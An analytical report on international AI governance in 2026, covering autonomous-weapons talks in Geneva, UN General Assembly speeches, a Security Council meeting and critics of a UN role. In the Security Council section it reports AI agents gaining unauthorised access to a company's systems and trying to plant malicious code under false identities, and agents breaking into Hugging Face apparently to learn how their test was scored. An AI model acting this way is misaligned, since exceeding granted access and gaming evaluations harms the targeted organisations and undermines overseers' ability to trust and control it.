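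Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a foreign ministry statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

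States have neither a treaty nor an agreement to negotiate one, so they missed the 2026 target, even in the weaker version that ABC News reported.

### Where the main powers stand

Russia is the firmest opponent. It voted against the Assembly's resolution in 2023, and diplomats told the Guardian that it was filibustering in Geneva. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

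The United States prefers each government to control its own weapons under existing law. The same diplomats thought the American delegation, unlike the Russian one, was looking for a compromise. But the United States has become more hostile to UN action on military AI more broadly. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it voted for a resolution on the subject in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, which it said could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

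China's position seems inconsistent. The Guardian listed it in November among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. But China had abstained in 2023, and in 2024 it declined to sign even a voluntary "blueprint" on military AI that 61 countries endorsed. Its narrow definition of autonomous weapons may explain this, because China can support a ban that would not cover the weapons it is likely to build.

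India voted against the resolution in 2023 and opposed strict wording in the 2024 expert talks. Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported that India had doubted the need for a new treaty.

The states pressing hardest for a treaty are mostly small or medium-sized military powers, including Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand. European support is weaker than it looks. France and Germany joined the Irish call for a negotiating mandate in October, but in November the Guardian named both among countries that resisted a binding law. Perhaps they wanted negotiations but not necessarily a binding result.

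### The arguments

Supporters of a ban often begin with accountability. "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law," Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR. Opponents reply that nobody proposes to hold machines accountable, because the commander who launches a weapon remains responsible, as Hinds also said. But a war crime usually requires intent or something close to it. A court could convict a commander who sent a drone into a crowded market, but would find it much harder to convict one who chose an empty field if the software then made an error that nobody expected.

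Several governments argue that existing law is enough. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive civilian harm, and many states must check new weapons for legality before using them. But few governments are known to do such checks routinely, and those that do rarely publish them. Existing law also doesn't specify how much control a person must keep over a weapon, so each army can decide for itself.

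Whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law probably depends on where an army uses them. Recognising a warship in the open sea is fairly easy. Judging whether an attack on a lorry would do excessive harm to the family living next to the road requires understanding the situation, and nobody has shown that a weapon can do this. The United States has said that autonomous weapons could be more precise, and machines do not panic or take revenge. These gains are plausible for some targets, but results from a test range are limited evidence of how a weapon would perform in a town full of smoke and civilians. A more precise weapon may also lead an army to strike more often. The two-tier draft addresses much of the American concern, since it would permit accurate systems under limits.

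The objection from dignity is that software, however good, should not decide whether a person dies. Hinds called this a "moral red line". As a sceptic can point out, artillery shells also kill people whom nobody has considered individually, but somebody decides to fire each shell at a particular place and time, and could decide not to. How much that difference matters is a moral judgement, and people who care only about the number of deaths will not be persuaded.

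The risk of escalation comes from speed. In May 2010 automated trading helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes, though most of the value soon returned. Two armed systems reacting to each other could start a battle just as fast, and the deaths could not be reversed. Keeping humans involved does not guarantee safety, because people have also started wars by mistake, but it gives governments time to call each other.

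Speed is also the core of the military case for autonomy. A gunner cannot aim at a missile that arrives in seconds, and a drone that needs a pilot is useless once the enemy jams its signal. A general who accepts a ban the enemy ignores may lose soldiers because of it. The case is strong for missile defence and for guidance towards a target a person has chosen, neither of which the draft would ban, but it is much weaker for weapons that seek out and attack people. According to the Guardian, even Ukraine, which needs such weapons as much as anyone, was among the states willing to consider a new protocol.

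Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute fears that autonomous weapons will spread, because criminals and armed groups can easily buy or build some of them. Those groups will not sign a treaty, but a treaty could still reduce what they can buy or steal by stopping factories from producing the most capable weapons. It could do little about software that anyone can download.

The objection that a ban would be hard to verify is harder to answer. A drone that asks a pilot for permission to strike and one that doesn't may differ by only a few lines of code, which an army could change overnight. Factory inspectors would learn almost nothing from looking at the drones. States could keep tamper-resistant records of who approved each strike and hand them over after a suspicious attack, but a government that meant to cheat would withhold them. The best reply is that many laws of war work without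 inspectors. The ban on blinding lasers has no verification system, yet armies have largely kept to it, though they gave up much less than they would by giving up autonomous weapons.

### A treaty without the great powers

The landmine campaign faced the same obstacle in 1996, when the parties to the weapons convention could agree on new restrictions but not on a ban. Canada invited willing states to negotiate outside the convention, and 14 months later 122 governments signed a treaty in Ottawa. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and states agreed on a text in 15 months. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons just as quickly.

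The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty, but the landmine ban changed how some countries outside it behaved. Dozens of countries stopped making anti-personnel mines, the trade in them almost ended, and for years the United States hardly used them. The treaties worked partly by making the weapons shameful, which is easier with a mine that maims a child years after a war than with a drone that hits a tank.

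That effect has weakened as governments have become more afraid of war. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and landmines in 2024. By early 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had left the landmine convention because they feared Russia. They had joined it in safer times, and some governments that now favour a treaty on autonomous weapons might leave it under similar pressure.

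Even so, the 98 states could learn more from a treaty of their own than from two more years of talks that Russia can block. They would have to settle how much control a person must keep over a weapon, and their arms companies would have to build to that standard. Countries that fight alongside them would face some pressure to follow it. The treaty would not stop Russia from using autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and its members would need to decide whether they could still defend themselves against an army that used them.

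## How did governments answer in the General Assembly and the Security Council?

The United States is the main opponent of international rules on AI in general, although Russia did the most to block rules on autonomous weapons. Less than an hour after Guterres spoke, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Most of the other leaders whom reporters quoted wanted more oversight but disagreed about who should provide it. Several worried more about being left without AI than about losing control of it.

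*AI at UNGA* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) cites a UN count showing that 128 delegations, about two-thirds of the membership, mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. It also reports that more leaders spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights. The rise since 2025 was probably much smaller, because the 2022 debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The count also doesn't distinguish passing mentions from detailed proposals.

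### Trump's case against control

Trump said AI was now "officially called super intelligence", but the leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence", according to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a future system that far surpasses people at nearly everything. If the word also covers ordinary chatbots, it is unclear which systems a promise to restrict superintelligence would apply to.

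Trump based part of his argument on the race with China. ABC News quotes him as saying that the United States was leading "by a lot" and that he would not "stifle growth of anything that's going to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He also compared people who warn about AI with people who, he claimed, had said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein traces this to a 2018 UN report, which said that the world might pass 1.5 degrees of warming in about 12 years, not that everyone would die. Trump was also wrong to call the two groups "the same people", since the most prominent warnings about AI that month came from the heads of American AI companies.

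"We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," Trump said of AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), but added that the United States would watch the technology closely. His government already exercises some control over AI. An American export-control decision had led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide in June, and his Treasury Secretary had just proposed exchanging incident warnings with China. He therefore seems to object to sharing control with other countries.

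The United States had already stated this policy in February, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and warned against "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). But the policy was a sharp change from March 2024, when the United States under Joe Biden sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Yet Trump had told the Assembly in September 2025 that he would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN would help. He may therefore find a narrow agreement on AI and biological weapons easier to accept than any other international rule on AI.

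Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that Trump and Guterres had both reduced the issue to something useless, one by making it "a science-fiction movie" and the other by making it "a nonissue". He thought the interesting question was which mechanisms would provide control. His complaint is fair about Guterres's line on killer robots, but less fair about the rest of the AI passage, which was mostly about testing, sharing information and oversight.

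### Macron, Lula and Lee

Emmanuel Macron wanted every region to have its own computing power, language models and AI industry. According to Xinhua, he said countries also needed "the capacity to audit these models", so they would not rely on a few companies. He called for action to protect children, and for closer cooperation on AI in space, defence and cybersecurity.

The two halves of Macron's proposal are in tension. A country that can audit a model doesn't have to trust the seller, and it can audit one without building its own if the developer gives it access or publishes the weights. But if every region builds its own frontier models, more developers will be racing and any agreement to slow down will need more signatories. Macron acknowledged that the race was under way and said France meant to take part.

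Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the president of Brazil, was harsher about the companies. He accused a handful of them of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He said that failing to regulate big technology companies and AI would be "an unforgivable historical omission". The next day, two of the leading companies sent their chief executives to brief the Security Council, which fits a little awkwardly with the charge of bypassing the UN, though such an appearance requires very little of a company and the Panel still has no right to see companies' data. Lula has also struggled to pass AI rules at home. Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

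President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea was mainly concerned with who would benefit from AI. He said it could drive prosperity but would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it". He offered to set up a global AI hub where international organisations, development banks, companies and universities would apply AI to problems such as climate change, health and food supply. According to Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, he also proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which people would share in technological progress through AI-based health care, social security, housing and other services. This is more an aspiration than a plan, and in the reported remarks he did not say who would pay for it.

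### Other voices in the Assembly

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the president of Türkiye, made the most ambitious legal proposal. He urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI, and said a common legal framework was "long overdue". The Council of Europe already has a binding treaty on AI, its 2024 convention. Türkiye is a member of the Council but was not among the first to sign. The main difference with a UN convention is that all 193 UN members could help write it, which would make it more legitimate but probably much slower to draft.

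Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix report. A limit on training compute would not affect Pakistan today, since nobody there trains models large enough to reach it. But if Pakistani developers ever reached the limit, it would keep them behind the companies that were ahead when it began. Pakistan has experience of this problem with nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and forbids every other member to build the bomb. Pakistan never joined the treaty and developed its own nuclear weapons.

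India has also put access before restriction. Its government decided in November 2025 that the country did not yet need a separate AI law. Wider access to AI resources was one of the official themes of the New Delhi summit, which India hosted three months later.

European leaders asked for firmer control. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, said countries could "compete, cooperate or slow down" and that he preferred cooperation. Spain urged restraint, according to SDGCounting and Kickert. The European Commission and 21 countries called on the same day for mandatory testing before release. Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine warned again that machines might soon decide what happens on the battlefield.

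### The Security Council meeting

France held the Security Council presidency in September and used it to call a meeting on AI and international security for the day after Guterres's address. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, explained why a month later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He cited the July attack on Hugging Face and a second set of incidents, in which versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to plant malicious code under false identities. He thought it naive to assume that governments knew of every case. Barrot wrote that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, but METR's investigators had concluded that most of the agents were trying to find out how the scoring worked. The mistake hardly affects his argument.

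Yoshua Bengio described what the agents had done and then discussed the companies. His text, published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, does not mention the Scientific Panel he co-chairs, and the Panel's mandate would not have allowed it to make the same recommendations. Diplomats who heard him introduced as Co-Chair could easily have mistaken his recommendations for the Panel's.

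Bengio described three threats that no country can contain alone: catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power, and loss of control. He wanted developers to prove a system's safety to independent experts before training it and again before deploying it. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants. Developers would have to report every security incident under a shared definition and carry liability insurance.

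Licensing would give a regulator the power to refuse permission, which incident reports do not. The insurance would encourage care because insurers charge careless clients more. It would help little with the worst disasters, which no insurer could afford to cover. Many governments cap the liability of nuclear operators partly for this reason. Bengio also asked states to agree that nobody should develop an AI system that "could cause large-scale harm". Taken literally, this would rule out much existing AI, since a model excellent at finding software flaws could be used to do such harm.

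He scorned the idea that the companies had no choice but to race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. Sam Altman told the same meeting that OpenAI was not locked in a race. Altman and Dario Amodei also wanted safeguards, but Bengio advised governments not to rely on the companies to slow down by themselves.

Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the atom at the start of the nuclear age. He said the world had to regulate AI as it had regulated the atom, "to make the most of its potential and avoid the worst", ABC News reported. According to Xinhua's Chinese service, he wanted states to write common rules under the UN and keep AI development from outpacing people's ability to understand and control it.

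The history of atomic energy only partly supports Barrot. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission on atomic energy, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan for international control. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not open until 1957, and France itself stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. Governments eventually regulated atomic energy, but several countries had built bombs by then.

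Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the executives were warning "in stark terms" that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and that "they are right". He said Britain would put control of AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and would seek a single set of global standards.

Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" the development of AI or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. Altman and Amodei had not asked for a pause, so his rejection of a new governance structure was the part that mattered. He added, "We want you, our allies and partners, to share in the benefits." Since 2025 the Trump administration has promoted exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications, so sharing in the benefits largely means buying American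 products. Countries that lost access to two Anthropic models overnight in June may wonder how secure their access to those products would be.

Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against forming "a petty us-vs.-them clique" that forced others to take sides, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He presumably had the United States in mind. Amodei's plan, published 11 days earlier, may also have annoyed him, because it would begin with an agreement among companies in democratic countries. Xinhua's Chinese service left out these remarks and reported that he called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security.

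As an alternative, Fu asked countries to promote open-source models. These give poorer countries a supplier that cannot cut them off, as Indonesian companies that built on downloaded models have found. They also suit China, whose companies make the strongest open models. But nobody can recall a published model, which makes the kind of licensing Bengio wants much harder to enforce. Fu's reported remarks do not address this problem.

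Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said each state should decide on its own controls and that any international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. Such a dialogue would leave little room for executives like the three who had just spoken. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, sounded much more urgent and said "today's hesitation" must not lead to "tomorrow's catastrophe".

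The Council apparently adopted nothing. News reports of the meeting mention no agreed text, and Barrot's account describes it as the first stage of an effort that will take time. The United States could have vetoed a resolution, and a presidential statement, the weaker alternative, would have needed all 15 members to agree. Given what Kratsios had said, neither could have created new rules. Barrot calls the effort "irreversible", which is optimistic because the United States had completely reversed its position in two years.

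### What would each government accept?

The speeches fall roughly into four groups.

| What they would accept | Governments | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Türkiye, Brazil, France | A UN convention, regulation of technology companies, common rules under the UN |
| Common standards | United Kingdom, Finland | One set of global standards, cooperation with strong controls |
| National control only | United States, Russia | No new global structures, or controls that each state sets for itself |
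| Access and capacity first | South Korea, China, Pakistan, India | A global AI hub, open models, pacing without gatekeeping |

The United States and Russia do not always agree. In February, Russia voted for the members of the Scientific Panel and the United States voted against them. Russia will discuss AI at the UN as long as it can block the result, whereas the Trump administration would rather not discuss it there. The access group is not opposed to safety rules. China has strict ones at home, and Pakistan supported pacing on a condition that the leading countries might be able to meet, for example by guaranteeing access to models and chips.

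Several governments' actions have differed from their statements. France wants common rules on AI, but in 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in trying to replace the EU's planned legal duties for the most general AI models with codes of conduct. The European Commission signed the call for mandatory testing ten months after proposing to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. China defends each country's freedom to choose its technology but restricts its public's access to foreign chatbots. In October it also proposed controls on its AI exports.

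South Korea's Lee spoke mostly about sharing the benefits of AI, but his country has had a general AI law since January 2026, with safety duties for the largest models. So a government that talks about access may be more willing to accept rules than its speech suggests.

Britain's position is the most delicate. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, now wants "a single set of global principles and standards", but he also used his visit to New York to praise an AI alliance with Washington (Carter, *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US*, 2026). On 30 November he asked nations to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Almost any government, including Trump's, could agree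 to this, because each could decide for itself what control means.

The G20 is a sensible place to try for more because it is small and includes the United States, China, Russia, India, Brazil, Türkiye, South Korea, France and the EU. But it works by consensus, so Trump could reject a strong text there as easily as in the Security Council. A member of parliament asked whether Britain's G20 presidency would cover the security of AI models, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister did not commit to any of these and said Britain would publish its priorities after the American presidency's summit in Miami that December.

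## What are the objections to a UN role in governing AI?

Britain plans to seek global AI standards through the G20, and many critics of the UN would agree that the work belongs elsewhere. Trump, Kratsios and the computer scientist Henry Hoffmann criticised what Guterres had said or asked for, but most other critics wrote about the UN's AI work in general, many of them before Guterres proposed his AI Risk Management Framework.

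### Would global rules slow innovation?

Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest official statement of this objection in February 2026, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that policy focused on speculative risks holds back competition, "entrenches incumbents" and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He cited nuclear power as a cautionary example, saying the world had left this source of abundance unused for decades.

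Nuclear power shows that bad rules can do harm, but it offers little evidence about international rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot license or forbid a reactor, and its statute requires it to promote nuclear energy. France built more than 50 reactors as a member of the agency, while construction in the United States almost stopped. National policy, costs and public opinion account for the difference.

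The worry about losing ground to rivals is more serious. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about three months behind the best closed ones. If a global rule required three months of testing before release, and American companies obeyed it while Chinese companies did not, much of the American lead could disappear. This is a good reason to reject a rule that only one side would keep, but not a rule that both sides keep and can check. It also doesn't apply to the UN's existing AI bodies, which cannot slow anyone down. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, made this last point in NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, saying that regulation stays in "sovereign jurisdictions".

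The Trump administration also accepts some delay and some cooperation. Tanner and colleagues report that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The same month Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that he also said officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. Sharing warnings about new AI risks, as Guterres asked the leading countries to do, would fit easily among those topics.

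Some sceptics of regulation want a small role for the UN rather than none. Nabil (2025) made that case in *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role*, a letter to the two ambassadors who were leading the negotiations on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Nabil wrote it for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a free-market group.

Joanna Bryson, who studies AI governance, distrusts a single set of rules for a different reason. In *Notes for UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), she warns that concentrating power makes regulatory capture easier and says that differences between countries' rules can be useful. When rules differ, a company that wants weak ones has to win over many regulators instead of one, and governments can see which approach works best. This argument is persuasive for most uses of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, but less so for dangers that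 cross borders, because one country's careless rules can still harm a neighbour with careful ones.

### Could authoritarian governments misuse the rules?

Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, so the majority for an AI rule could consist largely of governments that restrict their own citizens' speech. Freedom House, an American group that grades political rights and civil liberties, rates fewer than half of the world's countries as free. Kratsios warned in New Delhi that central management of AI in the name of safety increases the danger of "tyrannical control". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* raises the related concern that many governments, some of them not democracies, insisted on a say in shaping the Scientific Panel.

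Governments can also gain influence more quietly, through technical standards. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. A year later, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described how prominent Chinese institutions had become in the standards work of the UN's telecommunications agency in Geneva. A state-backed Chinese academy was leading an international effort on how to test large AI models, and those who write such tests help decide which models count as safe.

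The critics' best precedent is the UN Cybercrime Convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Project DisCo, a website backed by the technology industry, says the convention gives states sweeping powers to investigate almost any "serious crime" and could help authoritarian governments pursue journalists and activists abroad. The convention defines a serious crime as one that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that can jail people for five years for insulting the president could therefore ask another country for a critic's emails. However, the convention prohibits its use to suppress human rights, and a country may refuse a request it believes is political. How well these safeguards protect the critic depends on the officials who receive the request.

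The risk of censorship depends heavily on what an AI rule covers. A rule about false information would be very useful to a censor, but a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would be of little use. On 24 November Guterres told the Security Council that AI-driven falsehoods were one of three risks to peace, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If a global framework required companies to suppress such falsehoods, each government would probably decide for itself what was false. A framework limited to dangerous capabilities, testing and incident reports would avoid most of this problem.

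Staying away from the UN is a poor defence against Chinese influence there. CSIS expects China to fill the gap the United States has left, and a standards committee can more easily write rules that favour surveillance when no member objects.

### Can the UN enforce anything?

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says that the UN's current process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. Both countries can veto a Security Council decision, and a treaty can bind private companies only through national law. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said in July that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

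Guterres replied to this kind of doubt in November by saying that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy "because we acted to hold their makers to account". In aviation, though, it was mostly national regulators that held manufacturers to account. The UN's civil aviation agency agrees on safety standards with governments but cannot ground an aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, national and European authorities grounded the model.

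So a UN-linked regime can work without enforcement by the UN, if governments want to enforce it. Two environmental treaties show when they do.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has been a success. Governments negotiated it through the UN Environment Programme to phase out CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every UN member has joined, and together they have eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a treaty under the UN's climate convention that limited developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions, was a failure, or at least a disappointment. The countries that remained bound by its targets mostly met them, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012.

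| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the United States | Ratified it, having found that the benefits far exceeded the costs | Signed it but never ratified it |
| Alternatives | Manufacturers could develop substitutes for CFCs | Cheap alternatives to fossil fuels did not yet exist |
| Cost of staying out | Members restricted trade in CFCs with outsiders | None under the treaty |
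| Developing countries | Later deadlines, and a fund to pay for the change | No limits on emissions |

American interests explain much of the difference between the ozone and climate agreements. On ozone, the US government expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came to support international limits and was well placed to sell the substitutes. On climate, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, months before negotiators finished the Kyoto text. Canada joined Kyoto but announced in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target, that it was leaving. The penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, which a country could escape by leaving.

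Cheating on the Montreal Protocol was also easy to detect by measuring the air, which can't be done for secret AI training. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than it should have, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell soon afterwards.

Frontier AI has some of the features that helped the Montreal Protocol. Few companies build it, even fewer make the chips, and Guterres has proposed a fund for poorer countries. Macron's idea of making safety principles a condition of market access would work much like the trade restrictions on CFCs. But the present US government expects AI rules to do the country more harm than good, as the Senate did with Kyoto, and companies have no harmless substitute for a more capable model. The objection about enforcement therefore holds for now, though it would be much weaker if Washington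 decided that uncontrolled AI was the greater danger to Americans.

### Is the UN too slow and too poor?

Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, said in Geneva in July that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". The UN's timetable supports her view: Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, expects governments to review the Global Digital Compact, along with the Panel and the Dialogue, between October 2027 and August 2028. At the rate of progress the Panel cites, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete will double about three to six times between Guterres's speech and August 2028.

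Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, doubted on the eve of the speech that the executives' calls for a slowdown would change much there in the short run. But he pointed out in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that any state can propose a resolution at any time. Speed also depends on how governments design a treaty. Members of the Montreal Protocol can, by a two-thirds vote, tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind all members without another round of ratification. An AI treaty could let members lower a compute threshold in the same way, although the United States would be unlikely to accept being outvoted.

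The UN is also short of money. The United States is responsible for 22 percent of the UN's regular budget, which the General Assembly cut to about $3.45 billion for 2026. Before the worst of the cuts, Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) listed uncertain funding among the things that might hamper the Panel and the Dialogue.

But inspection need not cost much by the standards of the AI industry. The organisation that inspects chemical plants for banned weapons has recently run on less than €100 million a year. An AI inspectorate might cost several times as much, because it would need expensive computers and engineers who could earn far more at AI companies. Even at €400 million a year, a century of inspections would cost less than one large data centre. Governments could find the money if they wanted the inspections, but they might have more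 trouble finding enough engineers.

### Would a smaller group do better?

Columnist Rick Moran opposes giving the UN any power over AI. In PJ Media's *The UN Wants to Control Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025), he proposed that a small group of developed countries, including China, police "rogue nations" and operations that threaten to get out of control. This policing would be far more intrusive than anything Guterres has requested. The US government also preferred to work with like-minded countries, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, but these would presumably not include China.

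This objection is the hardest to answer for frontier AI. The United States and China had about 90 percent of the computing power in the best-known dataset of AI supercomputers, so an agreement between them would cover most of the systems that worry people. Two governments can also talk in secret, which matters when they discuss weaknesses in each other's defences. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion whose participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

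The existing small groups have been less impressive than the idea. In 2024 ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. The G7's leaders did not mention their reporting scheme for AI developers, the Hiroshima AI Process, in the texts of their June 2026 summit. The United States and China have built rival groups. Pax Silica, an American initiative on the supply chain for chips and AI, had 24 signatories by the summer. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Several participants in the discussion feared that the two groups would further divide the world into blocs.

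A deal between the US and China would also leave other countries to accept or ignore rules they had not written. But governments could start with a small agreement and let others join later. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on most nuclear tests in less than two weeks, and more than 100 other countries signed it later. Amodei similarly proposed to the Security Council that countries begin with narrow agreements that all of them could support, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

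### Do the UN's bodies duplicate others?

One objection is that the UN's new bodies add to an already crowded field. Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* cited a Council of Europe count of some 450 AI governance initiatives. The clearest overlap is between the UN's Scientific Panel, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs, and the *International AI Safety Report*, which he also chairs and which reviews much of the same research. The Panel covers a wider field, including development and human rights, and the General Assembly appointed its members, but a government official with little time to read about loss of control might reasonably wonder why there are two reports.

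Some critics conclude that the UN should govern AI through its existing agencies. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an article in a Yale journal, argues that a single global AI agency would struggle with such a broad subject and such divided members, and favors separate initiatives within those existing agencies. The health agency could deal with AI in medicine and the aviation agency with AI in aircraft. However, frontier models do not fit within any one agency's remit, because the same model can diagnose a disease and find a flaw in an airline's software.

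Others think the crowding gives the UN a useful role. *Should the UN govern global AI?* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2024) argued for distributed governance with many participants, and a speaker at the July discussion said the UN's most plausible role was conductor of an orchestra. Chatham House favours "translation keys" that let different national systems work together. It supports a Costa Rican proposal for a minimum set by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, would leave to national governments whatever they can do themselves and have the UN concentrate on problems such as monitoring AI incidents. This work is modest, but it is needed even within the United States, where New York and California have had to coordinate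 on what counts as an incident.

### Is the UN asking for too little?

Washington accuses the UN of overreach, but many campaigners and scholars complain that it has attempted too little. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, say that the Dialogue lacks the authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. They also object that both the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel described harms without clearly identifying the companies and governments responsible. They want mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines for harms that researchers have already documented well.

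Aneja and Gupta also question the assumption that poorer countries simply need more AI. Tech Policy Press's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* develops this criticism, arguing that the Panel identifies the concentration of compute, data and talent but recommends nothing that would redistribute control over them. This is partly unfair to the Panel, whose mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. The criticism applies better to Guterres, who was free to propose such measures but asked for a fund that would mostly help countries use and adapt AI.

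Safety advocates want faster action and stronger powers. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, told Axios (2025) that he wished for a quicker move towards global governance with full American support. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an international AI agency so that a few companies or powerful states do not decide the technology's future alone. Wendy Hall sat on Guterres's advisory body, which had postponed the question of an agency.

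An agency with real powers would address the complaint that UN bodies are weak, but creating one would require the consent of governments that object to the existing bodies. Aneja and Gupta suggest, more practically, that the Dialogue could give governments and campaigners tools such as model disclosure rules, procurement standards and methods of gathering evidence. A health ministry could refuse to buy an AI system whose developer would not disclose its test results, without needing US permission or a treaty.

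### How much is it worth that everyone is there?

Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world is represented. According to allAfrica, he said in Barbados on 23 November that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, because UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 and the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus in 2024. He probably meant discussions outside the UN.

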